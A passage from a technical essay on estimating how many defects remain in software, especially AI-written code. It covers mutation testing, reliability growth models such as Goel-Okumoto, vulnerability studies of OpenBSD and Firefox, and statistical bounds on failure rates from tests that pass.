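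These studies don't establish that the two hypotheses hold for AI-written code, because the defects came from established open-source projects. Some evidence favours the competent programmer hypothesis. Guo and colleagues found that models often repeat one-line mistakes that people once made, and those are close to what mutation operators produce. But an agent can also write a neat and thorough program for a slightly different task from the one it was given, and no small change would correct that program. If mistakes of this kind make up a larger share of AI agents' defects than of people's, fewer than 73% of the agents' defects will be coupled to mutants.

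### Mutants written by AI models

Mutation operators produce many changes that any reasonable test would detect. AI models can write mutants that look more like real mistakes, and they do this much better if they can see the tests.

Kiele and colleagues gave five models a programming problem, a correct solution and its tests, and asked for a subtle defect that would pass those tests. They then checked each mutant with a much larger set of hidden tests. On 164 problems from HumanEval, a standard collection of short Python exercises, the results were:

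| Source of mutants | Mutants made | Passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 164 | 144 (88%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 164 | 20 (12%) |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 2,841 | 126 (4%) |

Given feedback on which attempts had failed and up to two retries, Gemini succeeded on 161 of the 164 problems. Its mutants differed from the tool's by targeting cases the visible tests had left out. They were not clearly subtler, since a typical one still failed 10–30% of the hidden tests.

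These figures also show how limited a conventional score can be as a measure of the tests. The visible tests killed 1,473 of the tool's 1,778 mutants, not counting those that would not run or took too long. That is a mutation score of 83%, or 92% if every mutant that also survived the hidden tests was equivalent. Yet for nearly nine in ten of the same problems, Gemini found a defect that the visible tests missed.

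The common shortcut of treating every undetected mutant as equivalent can be badly wrong. Gemini wrote mutants for HumanEval and a second collection, and 65 of them survived even the hidden tests. One of the researchers read those 65 and found that only nine were equivalent, while 49 were real defects that the hidden tests had missed and seven depended on unclear instructions.

If a model designed mutants to survive the tests, the mutation score would be artificially low and couldn't be compared with a score based on fixed operators. Such mutants are more useful for finding the next test to write. In *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes mutants that evade the current tests and another writes tests to kill them, over several rounds. The resulting tests detected 8.56% more real Java defects than the best earlier method based on language models.

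A model that writes both the mutants (artificial defects) and the tests may overlook the same cases in each. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) therefore generates the mutants with a rule-based tool to keep them independent of the models it evaluates.

### How Google and Meta use it

*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) describes Google's system, which mutates only the lines that a programmer has just changed. Google could not mutate everything because it had about two billion lines of code at the time and ran more than 500 million tests a day. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), the system makes at most one mutant per line and shows some of the surviving mutants to the programmer and reviewers during code review. In an evaluation covering 760,000 changes, Google generated almost 17 million mutants and showed people about two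 million.

Google does not use a mutation score to judge its tests. *Sentinel* (2021) explains that a score should be based on all possible mutants, whereas Google generates only some of them and tries to leave out uninteresting ones. Each surviving mutant suggests a test that somebody might write.

Meta's system, ACH, starts from a description of a particular worry, such as a past privacy defect. An AI model writes a mutant with a similar defect that the current tests miss, then writes a test to kill it. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) report in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* that ACH examined 10,795 classes and made 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of them as behaving differently from the original, and produced 571 new tests.

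Engineers in trials at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they were given, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 did not increase line coverage, so a team that kept only the tests that increased it would have discarded almost half.

About a quarter of ACH's mutants were trivially equivalent to the original code. These would distort a mutation score, but they do little harm at Meta, because ACH proposes only tests that have killed a mutant. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that this avoids the equivalent-mutant problem, since no test can kill an equivalent mutant.

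### Why a score is not a defect count

Google and Meta use mutants to improve tests, which doesn't require anyone to know how many defects the program has. An overseer who wants that number needs more than the score. Suppose three programs each have tests with a mutation score of 90%, and the programmers repair every defect that the tests reveal:

| Program | Defects before testing | Share that the tests find | Defects repaired | Defects remaining |
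|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| C | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |

The score is the same in all three cases because it depends on the share of artificial changes (mutants) that the tests detect. B has more defects left than A because it started with more. C has more left than B because its defects are harder for the tests to find than the mutants are.

To turn a score into an estimate, the overseer has to assume that the tests are as likely to find a real defect as to kill a mutant. The mutants then work like Mills's seeded defects. If the tests revealed n real defects and the mutation score is s, the estimates are:

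total = n / s, and remaining = n × (1 − s) / s

For B, this gives 180 / 0.9 = 200 defects in total and 20 remaining, which is correct. For C, it gives 100 / 0.9, or about 111 defects in total, so the overseer would expect about 11 remaining defects when there are 100.

The study by Just and colleagues gives some idea of how far off the assumption might be. Suppose 73% of a program's defects resemble mutants and the tests find 90% of them, but only 30% of the others. Recall is then 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 74%. If the tests had revealed 180 defects, the total would be about 244 and 64 would remain, more than three times the original estimate. The 30% is invented, and the real rate could be close to zero for a flaw that its author hid behind a rare input.

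As with seeds, adding more mutants does not help if the real defects are harder to find than the mutants. The confidence interval for the score would also be too narrow, because one test often kills dozens of mutants of the same few lines.

The formula also needs n, which may not have been recorded if an AI agent wrote the code. An agent typically runs its tests, fixes whatever fails and submits the code once everything passes. The overseer then receives a score of 90% without knowing whether the agent fixed two defects or 200. Somebody could count n from the agent's log of failed tests, after separating failures caused by defects in the code from those caused by bad tests. The score must also be measured on the tests that found those defects, excluding any tests the agent added later.

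A team could instead compare mutation scores with the number of defects later found in its own past projects. Results so far are modest. In their review of earlier work, Papadakis and colleagues mention one study in which mutation scores improved predictions of the number of remaining defects, and another that found only weak correlations between the scores and later repairs.

### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

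All of this assumes that the tests check for the right behaviour. An agent that misunderstands the specification may write the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

Suppose the library's specification states that `price` is in cents and the fee is in euros, but the agent overlooks this and treats both as euros. In its tests, a 30-euro book has a price of 30, so the function passes and the tests kill every mutant that can be killed. In real use, the catalogue supplies a price of 3,000. A borrower who is 40 days late with a 30-euro book must pay 80 euros, because the limit has no effect until the book is more than 1,500 days late. The mutation score is still 100%, and further tests from the same agent would make the code look better tested without exposing the error.

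Zhao and colleagues describe a real Java method that was supposed to compare two pieces of text, even if they were stored in different types of object. The defective version treated "abc" in one type as unequal to "abc" in another. A model given the corrected method wrote a test that required the right result, but when given the defective method, it wrote a test that required the wrong one. If a mutation tool had happened to repair the defect, that test would have failed, and the tool would have counted the repair as a killed mutant.

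Mutation testing has to begin with tests that pass on the original program. A test that required the right answer would have failed on the defective program, so the tool's user would have had to remove the one test that exposed the defect. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that mutation scores do not apply when the purpose of testing is to find out whether the code is already defective. Coverage was not a good substitute, since it correlated only weakly with defect detection when the models wrote tests from defective code.

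The most direct remedy is to have somebody else write tests from the specification without looking at the code. In the experiment by Sion and April, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services and its own tests for them, five times each. Other sessions, which had not seen the first session's reasoning or tests, then wrote more tests. The researchers measured both the mutation score and the share of 46 seeded defects that each set of tests found:

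| Who wrote the tests | Mutation score | Seeded defects found |
|---|---|---|
| The session that wrote the code | 95.2% | 85.1% |
| New Claude session, from the specification only | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| New Claude session, from the specification and the code together | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| New Claude session, from the specification first and then the code | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification first and then the code | 96.6% | 85.1% |

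The first session's tests missed about 5% of mutants but 15% of seeded defects. GPT-5.5's tests had a slightly higher mutation score but found no more of the seeded defects. An overseer who used the mutation score to estimate recall would have overestimated it in every row. GPT-5.5's result does not show whether a different company's model makes a better tester, because Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and one may simply be better at this task.

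The experiment is weaker evidence about shared misunderstandings, because all 15 programs were correct and so none occurred. The first session's tests were worse because that session had implemented some subtle rules correctly without testing them. For instance, one service had to recognise a repeated payment request from the same user even if the user had logged out and back in. The original tests still passed when a seeded defect broke this rule.

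The new sessions did help with unclear requirements. The researchers deliberately left some points in one specification open, including whether a case-insensitive search should also ignore case for letters outside the basic English alphabet. Sessions that worked from the specification alone raised this question in four of five runs, while the session that wrote the code never raised it. A person can answer such a question before the agent builds its own guess into the code and the tests.

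Another remedy is to test properties, which are rules that should hold for every input. A tool checks each one on hundreds or thousands of generated cases. In the library example, one property is that the fee is never negative, and any input with negative days would expose the missing check. Another is that the fee never exceeds the price of the book.

The second property helps only if its author has read the specification correctly. Someone who noticed that the price is in cents would write `100 * late_fee(days, price) <= price`, which fails for a 30-euro book that is 40 days late. The agent that missed this would write `late_fee(days, price) <= price`, and the function would pass every time. Having the original agent write the properties therefore gives the overseer more test cases but not a second reading of the specification.

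Independent tests can also be wrong. Sion and April found that 0.7–2.3% of the tests from the new sessions rejected correct behaviour, and a single wrong test can block a release. Even after the researchers corrected a fault in their testing software, the tests written from the specification first and then the code would still have blocked a correct program in eight of 15 cases with Claude, though in none with GPT-5.5. When the code and an independent test disagree, a person has to look up what the specification requires and, if it is unclear, ask whoever wrote it.

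## Reliability growth models: forecasting defects from the rate of discovery

A dated log of discoveries shows how many defects a team has found, which a mutation score does not, and whether discoveries are slowing down. A team that finds 60 defects in its first four weeks of testing and 24 in the next four is probably running out of defects to find. Reliability growth models extend the curve of past discoveries to estimate how many remain.

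### From a falling rate to a total

Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published one of the earliest models in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with N defects, that each defect causes failures at the same rate φ, and that programmers repair a defect perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. After i − 1 repairs, N − i + 1 defects remain, so the program's failure rate is:

φ × (N − i + 1)

Suppose a program has ten defects (N = 10) and φ is 0.02 per hour. The failure rate starts at 0.2 per hour, so the first failure takes five hours on average. Once one defect remains, the average wait is 50 hours. In practice nobody knows N, but analysts can estimate it from how quickly the waits lengthen.

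In 1979, Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto applied the same idea to the average number of discoveries. Let μ(t) be the expected number of defects found by time t and a the expected total. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of defects that remain, then:

dμ/dt = b(a − μ)

The number remaining, a − μ, therefore shrinks by the same percentage every week, like a radioactive substance. If the team has found nothing at the start, the solution is:

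μ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Take the team that has found 60 defects by week 4 and 84 by week 8. Let x = e^(−4b), the share of the remaining defects that survive four weeks of testing. The two totals give two equations:

60 = a(1 − x) and 84 = a(1 − x²)

Dividing the second by the first gives 84/60 = 1 + x, so x is 0.4. Then a = 60/0.6 = 100, and b = −ln(0.4)/4, or about 0.23 per week. The model estimates that 16 defects remain, that the team will find about ten of them in weeks 9 to 12, and that reducing the 16 to five would take about five weeks.

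These figures are very uncertain. If the team had found 30 defects in the second four weeks instead of 24, the same calculation would give 30 remaining defects instead of 16. A 95% interval for the number remaining runs from 6 to 58, and that accounts only for chance in how the 84 discoveries were divided between the two periods. If the second period had produced as many discoveries as the first, the model would give no finite estimate of the total, because the discovery rate would not have fallen.

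### What the other models assume

Researchers have published more than a hundred growth models. Most of them relax one of the assumptions that Jelinski and Moranda made. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, sets out the formulas of the main ones:

| Model | Main assumption | Expected discoveries by time t |
|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | every remaining defect is equally likely to turn up | a(1 − e^(−bt)) |
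| Delayed S-shaped | it takes time to trace a failure to its defect | a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)) |
| Inflection S-shaped | finding some defects exposes others | a(1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + ψe^(−bt)) |
| Musa-Okumoto | early repairs help more than later ones | (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt) |

The S-shaped models suit projects where testers find defects slowly at first. Testers may need a few weeks to learn the program, or one defect may stop the program from reaching the code that contains another. The rate of discovery rises and later falls, so a graph of the total defects found over time looks like a stretched S.

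In the Musa-Okumoto model, λ₀ is the initial failure rate, and each repair reduces the rate by the same percentage. Early repairs therefore reduce it the most, which makes sense if testers tend to start by finding the defects that cause the most failures. The curve of cumulative failures gets steadily flatter but never levels off, so the model sets no limit on the total number of defects.

The Littlewood-Verrall model, from 1973, allows for repairs that make a program worse. It treats the failure rate after each repair as a random draw from a distribution whose average falls with each repair. A draw can still be higher than the last one, as happens when a fix breaks something else. The model predicts the time to the next failure but doesn't estimate the number of defects.

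Several of these models can fit the same log and still disagree about the future. All three curves below pass exactly through 60 defects at week 4 and 84 at week 8:

| Model | Week 12 | Week 52 | Eventual total | Discoveries per week at week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | 88 | 89 | 89 | 2.3 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 94 | 100 | 100 | 3.7 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 99 | 159 | no limit | 4.6 |

The estimate of remaining defects is 5, 16 or unlimited, depending on the model. Estimates of the current discovery rate are much closer, within a factor of two, because the rate at week 8 depends less on the unobserved part of the curve. A longer log with weekly counts would help to choose between the curves, but it still wouldn't contain data from week 52.

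### How researchers test the predictions

Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) pointed out in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* that different models can give very different answers for the same program. They proposed ways for a user to check which model predicts well on that program, instead of looking for the best model in general.

The basic check is one-step-ahead prediction. A researcher fits a model to the first 20 intervals between failures, predicts the 21st, and compares the prediction with what happened. The researcher then adds the 21st interval to the data and predicts the 22nd. This is a harder test than measuring how well the model matches the data it was fitted to.

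A u-plot shows whether the predictions are wrong in a consistent direction. Before each failure, the model gives a probability that the failure will arrive within any given time. Once the failure arrives, u is the probability the model gave for a wait that short or shorter. If the predictions are right, about half of the u values should be below 0.5 and about a tenth should be below 0.1. If 70% are below 0.5, failures are arriving sooner than predicted and the model is too optimistic.

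Brocklehurst explains that a user can then correct later predictions for this bias, in the example by reading the model's 50% as 70%. Brocklehurst also describes a likelihood ratio for comparing two models. For each observed interval, the researcher divides the probability density that the first model gave it by the density that the second gave it, and multiplies the ratios into a running product. If the product keeps growing, the first model is predicting better.

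These methods test short-range predictions, but an overseer who wants to know how many defects remain needs a long-range one. For weeks 9 to 12, the three curves in the table predict about 4, 10 and 15 discoveries. Four more weeks of testing would probably rule out either the lowest or the highest curve, but could easily leave both Goel-Okumoto, which puts the total at 100 defects, and Musa-Okumoto, which sets no limit on the total.

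Old projects are little help in testing predicted defect totals, because nobody usually knows how many defects they had. Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, list this among the problems with the public data. Two of the most widely used collections date from 1979 and 1996, and many data sets are small. Sparse data make a model's parameters unstable, which matters most early in testing, when a forecast would be most useful.

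To work around the shortage, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial histories generated from four growth models. On 60 real data sets, its predictions were up to 23.3% more accurate than those of the traditional models. But all four growth models level off at a finite total, so the artificial histories included no examples of a program that keeps gaining defects.

### An audit of what a fitted curve can support

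The shape of a curve matters because the curve can approach a finite total only if discoveries slow down. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) examines how much one can infer from a fitted curve's shape about the process that produced the failures. It counts the curve's inflections, the points where its growth switches between speeding up and slowing down.

In one example, Huynh fitted a growth model with a logistic discovery rate to the first 14 days of IBM Entry, a published history of 46 failures over 21 days. The fitted curve speeds up throughout those 14 days, but if extended to day 21 it starts to slow down at about day 14.6. A user could correctly report that the curve has an inflection, even though the inflection comes after all the data used to fit it. For the same history, the Goel-Okumoto curve has no inflection, the delayed S-shaped curve has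 one, and the curve from a more flexible model has two.

In the main test, Huynh's software certified the shapes of 169 of 174 valid curves, and all 169 results matched an independent calculation. It did not certify the other five.

Inferring the true shape from data was much harder. Huynh simulated 1,000 failure histories from known curves and fitted a model to each. In 355 cases, the fitted curve had a different number of inflections from the true one. Huynh also tried a procedure that gives a range of possible answers when the data are unclear. For 200 histories with an inflection at the edge of the observation period, it gave a single answer only 22 times, and 11 of those were wrong.

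Huynh chose difficult cases, so these rates don't indicate how often the shape is misidentified in ordinary projects. They also apply to only one statistical procedure. But an overseer usually has to decide at the very end of the observation period whether a recent fall in discoveries is the start of a lasting decline.

### Vulnerabilities in OpenBSD

Security researchers have applied growth models to vulnerabilities, the defects that attackers can exploit, to find out whether old software gets safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla found that the available data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. If the rate is constant, finding and fixing vulnerabilities hardly reduces the number left for attackers.

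In their 2006 study *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter got a more encouraging result from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They took version 2.3, released in May 1998, as a baseline and collected the vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years. They then read earlier versions of the code to find when each one was introduced. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the baseline.

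Tracing them this way kept new defects out of the count, so the number of baseline vulnerabilities could only fall. The baseline code also lasted, with at least 61% of the lines in the final version unchanged since 1998. People reported 58 of the baseline vulnerabilities in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, and a statistical test confirmed the decline.

Ozment and Schechter fitted seven growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests of fit and one-step-ahead prediction. With this model, they estimated that the rate of reports fell from 0.051 per day at the start to 0.024 at the end, or from about 19 a year to about nine. They also used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the baseline vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

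The rates are easier to defend than the percentage, because the logarithmic model is the Musa-Okumoto curve, which never levels off and so has no total from which to calculate a share. Because only one of the seven models succeeded, its success is only modest support for its account of how people find vulnerabilities.

The rate of reports also depends on how hard people look. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were searching, how long they spent or how skilled they were. If half of the searchers had moved to another system in 2002, reports would have fallen without OpenBSD becoming any safer. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the number of people committing vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have found more vulnerabilities, or more vulnerabilities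 may have required more people to fix them, and a log of fixes alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell from release to release, though newly written code was not reliably safer than older code. The data include only vulnerabilities found by 2020. People had less time to search recent releases, so those releases appeared safer than they were.

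In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old defect in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The defect dates from around 1999, so it may not have been in the 1998 baseline, but it went unnoticed throughout the periods both studies covered.

### When the number of defects keeps changing

OpenBSD's old code stayed mostly the same for years, which is the situation growth models were designed for. AI agents can rewrite a module in an afternoon. The rewrite removes whatever undiscovered defects the old version had and adds an unknown number of new ones, but the defects recorded in the log are still those found in the old version.

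Yim raises the same objection for any software that developers update daily or weekly. The number of defects keeps changing as developers add and remove them, and so does the rate of detection, because the team extends its tests. Simple one-parameter curves were a poor fit for Yim's own data, which cover seven years of outages at large machine-learning services.

The Goel-Okumoto equation shows how much damage this does. Suppose agents add g defects a week while the team finds a share b of the remaining defects, R. Then:

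dR/dt = g − bR

The number of remaining defects, R, eventually settles at g/b, and from then on the team finds g defects a week. If agents add five defects a week (g = 5) and the team finds 23% of the remaining defects each week (b = 0.23), about 22 remain at any time. If the team finds only 2.3% a week, about 220 remain. The team finds five defects a week in both cases, so it can't tell from a steady discovery rate alone how many defects remain, only how fast agents are adding them.

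The model can still forecast discoveries when repairs add defects. Suppose each repair introduces a new defect with probability q, and the new defects are as easy to find as the old ones. The number of defects still falls by a fixed percentage each week, only more slowly, so discoveries still follow a Goel-Okumoto curve. In the worked example, the team should still expect 16 more discoveries. If q is 25%, 12 of those defects are in the code now, and repairs will add the other four.

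Goel and Okumoto adapted the Jelinski-Moranda model to imperfect repairs by making the failure rate proportional to N − p(i − 1). Yim describes p as the probability of an imperfect repair, but it has to be the probability of a successful one, because otherwise a team that never made a mistake would never reduce the failure rate. Goel and Okumoto's adjustment stops working if an agent's repairs add defects that are harder to find than the ones they remove. The logged failure rate would then fall as hard defects replaced easy ones, and the code would appear to be improving.

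Yim forecasts outages directly instead of estimating defects. TimesFM, an AI model trained on many kinds of time series, gave the most accurate forecasts of the total number of outages in the next month, with errors 1.3% to 12.4% smaller than those of the next best method. No single method was best for all eight causes of outage that Yim examined separately. Such forecasts can help a team plan staffing, but they give no information about defects that have not yet caused an outage.

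### Firefox in 2026

A growth model also depends on the team searching in roughly the same way throughout. Mozilla in 2026 is the clearest example of what happens when the search method changes. Firefox is largely human-written, and some of the defects in this case are 15 or 20 years old, so the example concerns AI reviewing code rather than writing it.

In early 2026, Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks and sent Mozilla 112 reports. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 22 of them described security flaws, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla fixed the 22 flaws in Firefox 148, released on 24 February. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mythos Preview, a stronger model, later found 271 security defects that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, including 180 of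 high severity.

The monthly totals, which include fixes from all sources, show how sudden the change was:

| Period | Security defects fixed per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 to 30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Mozilla attributes the increase from 22 to 271 to both better models and a better system for using them. It had meanwhile built its own system for running models on many files in parallel, making them demonstrate each defect with a test, and removing duplicates. This system had already found many new vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 before Mozilla switched models, so the increase does not measure the difference between the two models.

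The 2025 figures would have given a growth model little basis for estimating the total number of vulnerabilities, because the rate of fixes was flat. About 25 fixes a month would be consistent with 250 vulnerabilities in the code if searchers found 10% of them each month, or 2,500 if they found 1%. The 423 fixes in April alone exceed the lower figure, and Mozilla says that hidden defects remain.

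In the worked example, the Goel-Okumoto model predicts after week 8 that the team will find about ten defects in weeks 9 to 12. Suppose the team switches to a much stronger AI reviewer, and discoveries instead rise by the same factor as Firefox's did between March and April, about 6.5. They go from 24 in the previous four weeks to 156, which brings the running total to 240 and shows that the earlier estimate of 100 total defects was wrong. Refitting the model doesn't help, because the best-fitting curve for 60, 24 and 156 discoveries accelerates and has no finite total.

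A smaller jump is more dangerous because the refitted model still gives a plausible answer. If the team finds 40 defects in weeks 9 to 12, the running total is 124 and the best-fitting curve levels off at about 239. The estimate of remaining defects rises from 16 to about 115, even though the team has just repaired 40 more.

The original forecast might have been correct for the reviewers who produced the log. Suppose the program contained 100 defects that the first reviewers could find and 200 that they could not. By week 8, they had found 84 of the 100. The new reviewer then found the other 16 plus 140 of the 200, for a total of 156. The first eight weeks of the log contained no information about those 200 defects, so no curve fitted to it could have predicted them.

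An overseer can cause the same kind of jump without changing models. In the PROBE tests, Paina and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest, and the number of findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636. In a log that records only the dates of findings, this increase would look like a sudden deterioration in the code.

### A forecast from the dates of fixes

Paina and colleagues also made one of the most careful recent forecasts of this kind. They used the dates on which maintainers fixed the PROBE defects over 18 months to estimate how many more defects in the January 2025 code the maintainers would fix.

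They avoided two of the problems described above. Like Ozment and Schechter, they counted only defects that were in the original version. They also measured time in bug-fixing changes instead of days, because the number of such changes varied from 175 to 378 a month. This kept a month with few fixes from being mistaken for a sign that defects were scarce.

The forecast covers the 17 projects with at least 25 known defects each, which account for 2,445 of the benchmark's 2,457 defects. Paina and colleagues fitted exponential, Weibull and lognormal curves. The exponential curve has the same form as the Goel-Okumoto model. The Weibull curve allows the chance of fixing each remaining defect to rise or fall over time. The lognormal curve has a heavy tail, so fixes can continue at a low rate for a very long time.

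To test the curves, they fitted them to the first half of each project's fixes and calculated how many of the known defects should fall in the second half. The actual number was 1,049:

| Curve | Second-half fixes | Total within 5 years | Within 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

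The lognormal curve did best, but all three curves underestimated the number of fixes in the second half. The five-year forecast of about 5,200 to 5,900 fixes is more than twice the number already made. This range reflects only the difference between the three curves and is not a confidence interval. The forecast also assumes that maintainers keep working at the same pace. If they start using AI reviewers as Mozilla did, they could reach the five-year total much sooner.

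The last column shows the danger of long extrapolations. The best-fitting curve implies that maintainers would eventually fix 747,859 defects in about 1.1 million lines of code, or about two for every three lines. That figure is not credible, and Paina and colleagues use it to show how much the total depends on assumptions about what happens after the data end. They point out that a curve that stopped at the end of the 18 months would fit the data equally well and predict no further fixes.

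The 2,445 defects already fixed are therefore a minimum for the original number, but the data give no maximum. Even a perfect forecast of fixes would leave out defects that maintainers never notice or never bother to fix.

### When a growth model is still useful

Growth models work best on code that has stopped changing, such as a release candidate in testing. If development can't stop, the team can pick one version as a baseline and count only defects that were already in it. Ozment and Schechter identified those defects by hand, while Paina and colleagues used an AI agent with access to the project's history. The forecast then applies only to the baseline code that remains, which may not be much after a few months of rewriting by agents.

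The team should plot discoveries against search effort instead of dates. With AI reviewers, a natural unit of effort is one complete run over the code, with the model, instructions and effort setting held fixed. If the first 100 runs find 60 defects and the next 100 find 24, the earlier calculation applies with runs in place of weeks. When the team changes the model or the instructions, it should start a new curve, because the old one describes what a different reviewer could find.

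Jelinski and Moranda assumed that testers use a program as its customers will. If they do, a falling failure rate in testing should carry over to real use. A log of the defects that AI reviewers find by reading the source can't be used to predict failures after release in this way, since reviewers may spend a week finding defects that customers would never trigger.

Fitted curves are safest for short-range forecasts. A team could fit three or four models, discard any whose one-step-ahead predictions have been poor, and use the rest to estimate how many defects the next two weeks of similar work will uncover. If the remaining models agree on about 10, the team can reasonably use that number to decide how many people to keep on repairs. If the actual number is 40, the team knows that either the code or the search has changed, and it should find out which before releasing anything.

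These models need a fairly long list of discovered defects. Kim and colleagues note that safety-critical systems often don't produce one, because their developers work to make defects rare. If testing finds no more than one or two failures, there is no curve to fit, and the overseer has to base an estimate on the number of tests the program has passed.

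## Bounds on failure from testing that finds little or nothing

When a program passes thousands of tests without failing, the overseer can use the result to put an upper limit on θ, the probability that a request causes a failure. The overseer doesn't need to know how many defects the program has, because the limit is on failures in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in real use, and the program handles all of them correctly. If requests fail independently, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of θ that makes this chance 5%:

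(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When no tests fail, statisticians use the rule of three, which sets the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of tests, with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 clean tests support a bound of 1 in 1,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3.

Of the three payment services described earlier, B charges customers twice on one request in 1,000, so it would have a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. Service A has 200 cosmetic defects but fails on one request in 50,000, so it would have a 94% chance of passing the same tests. Software can therefore pass every test and still have many defects.

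At a million requests a day, a bound of 1 in 1,000 still allows 1,000 failures a day. To support a bound of one failure a day, the team would need three million tests without a failure, equal to three days of traffic.

If a few tests fail, the bound rises:

| Failures in n tests | 95% upper bound | With 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1 in 630 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1 in 480 |

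These bounds apply to an unchanged program. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work showing that, after a defect is repaired, it is more cautious to keep the old test results and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. In their example, meeting a target takes 4,602 tests in total if none fail, 9,229 if one fails, and 13,855 if two fail.

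### How much the prior matters

Like Mills's confidence figure, the 95% is the chance that testing exposes a program worse than the bound, not the chance that a program that passed meets the bound. To calculate that second chance, the overseer also needs a prior, which states how likely each failure rate was before testing.

Suppose the program fails on either one request in 10,000 or one in 1,000. It would pass 3,000 tests without a failure 74% of the time at the lower rate and 5% of the time at the higher rate. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, passing every test makes the lower rate 94% likely. If the overseer initially gave the lower rate a 10% chance, passing every test makes it only 62% likely.

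A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests it gives:

P(θ ≤ b) = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹

For 3,000 tests and b = 0.001, this is 95%, which almost exactly matches the rule of three. But the uniform prior isn't neutral, because it implies a 99.9% chance, before any testing, that the program fails on more than 1 in 1,000 requests.

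Few overseers could defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs and uses the prior that gives the worst answer among those that fit them. Salako and Muhammad applied it to a program that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 requests correctly. With the uniform prior, this takes 4,602 clean tests. The number rose to 46,861 when they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of θ: below one in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000.

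The tenfold increase comes entirely from not knowing how the belief is spread within each range. The worst prior puts nearly all of that belief on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200, which only just misses the target of about 1 in 4,600. Because the two rates are so close, it takes a great many tests to tell them apart.

### The limits argued in 1993

Some systems need failure rates far below those in these examples. US rules for civil aircraft require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

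The same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system whose chance of failing on a 10-hour flight is one in a billion. It would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours:

| Copies tested at once | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
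| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take three times as many hours without a failure. Reliability growth curves didn't help either. When Butler and Finelli extended one from an experimental program, they found that 23 defects had to be removed and that finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one that receives an input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. In practice, though, systems that receive fewer inputs tend to do more work on each one, and somebody also has to check each answer.

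Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. Starting from a prior meant to represent ignorance, they found that after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

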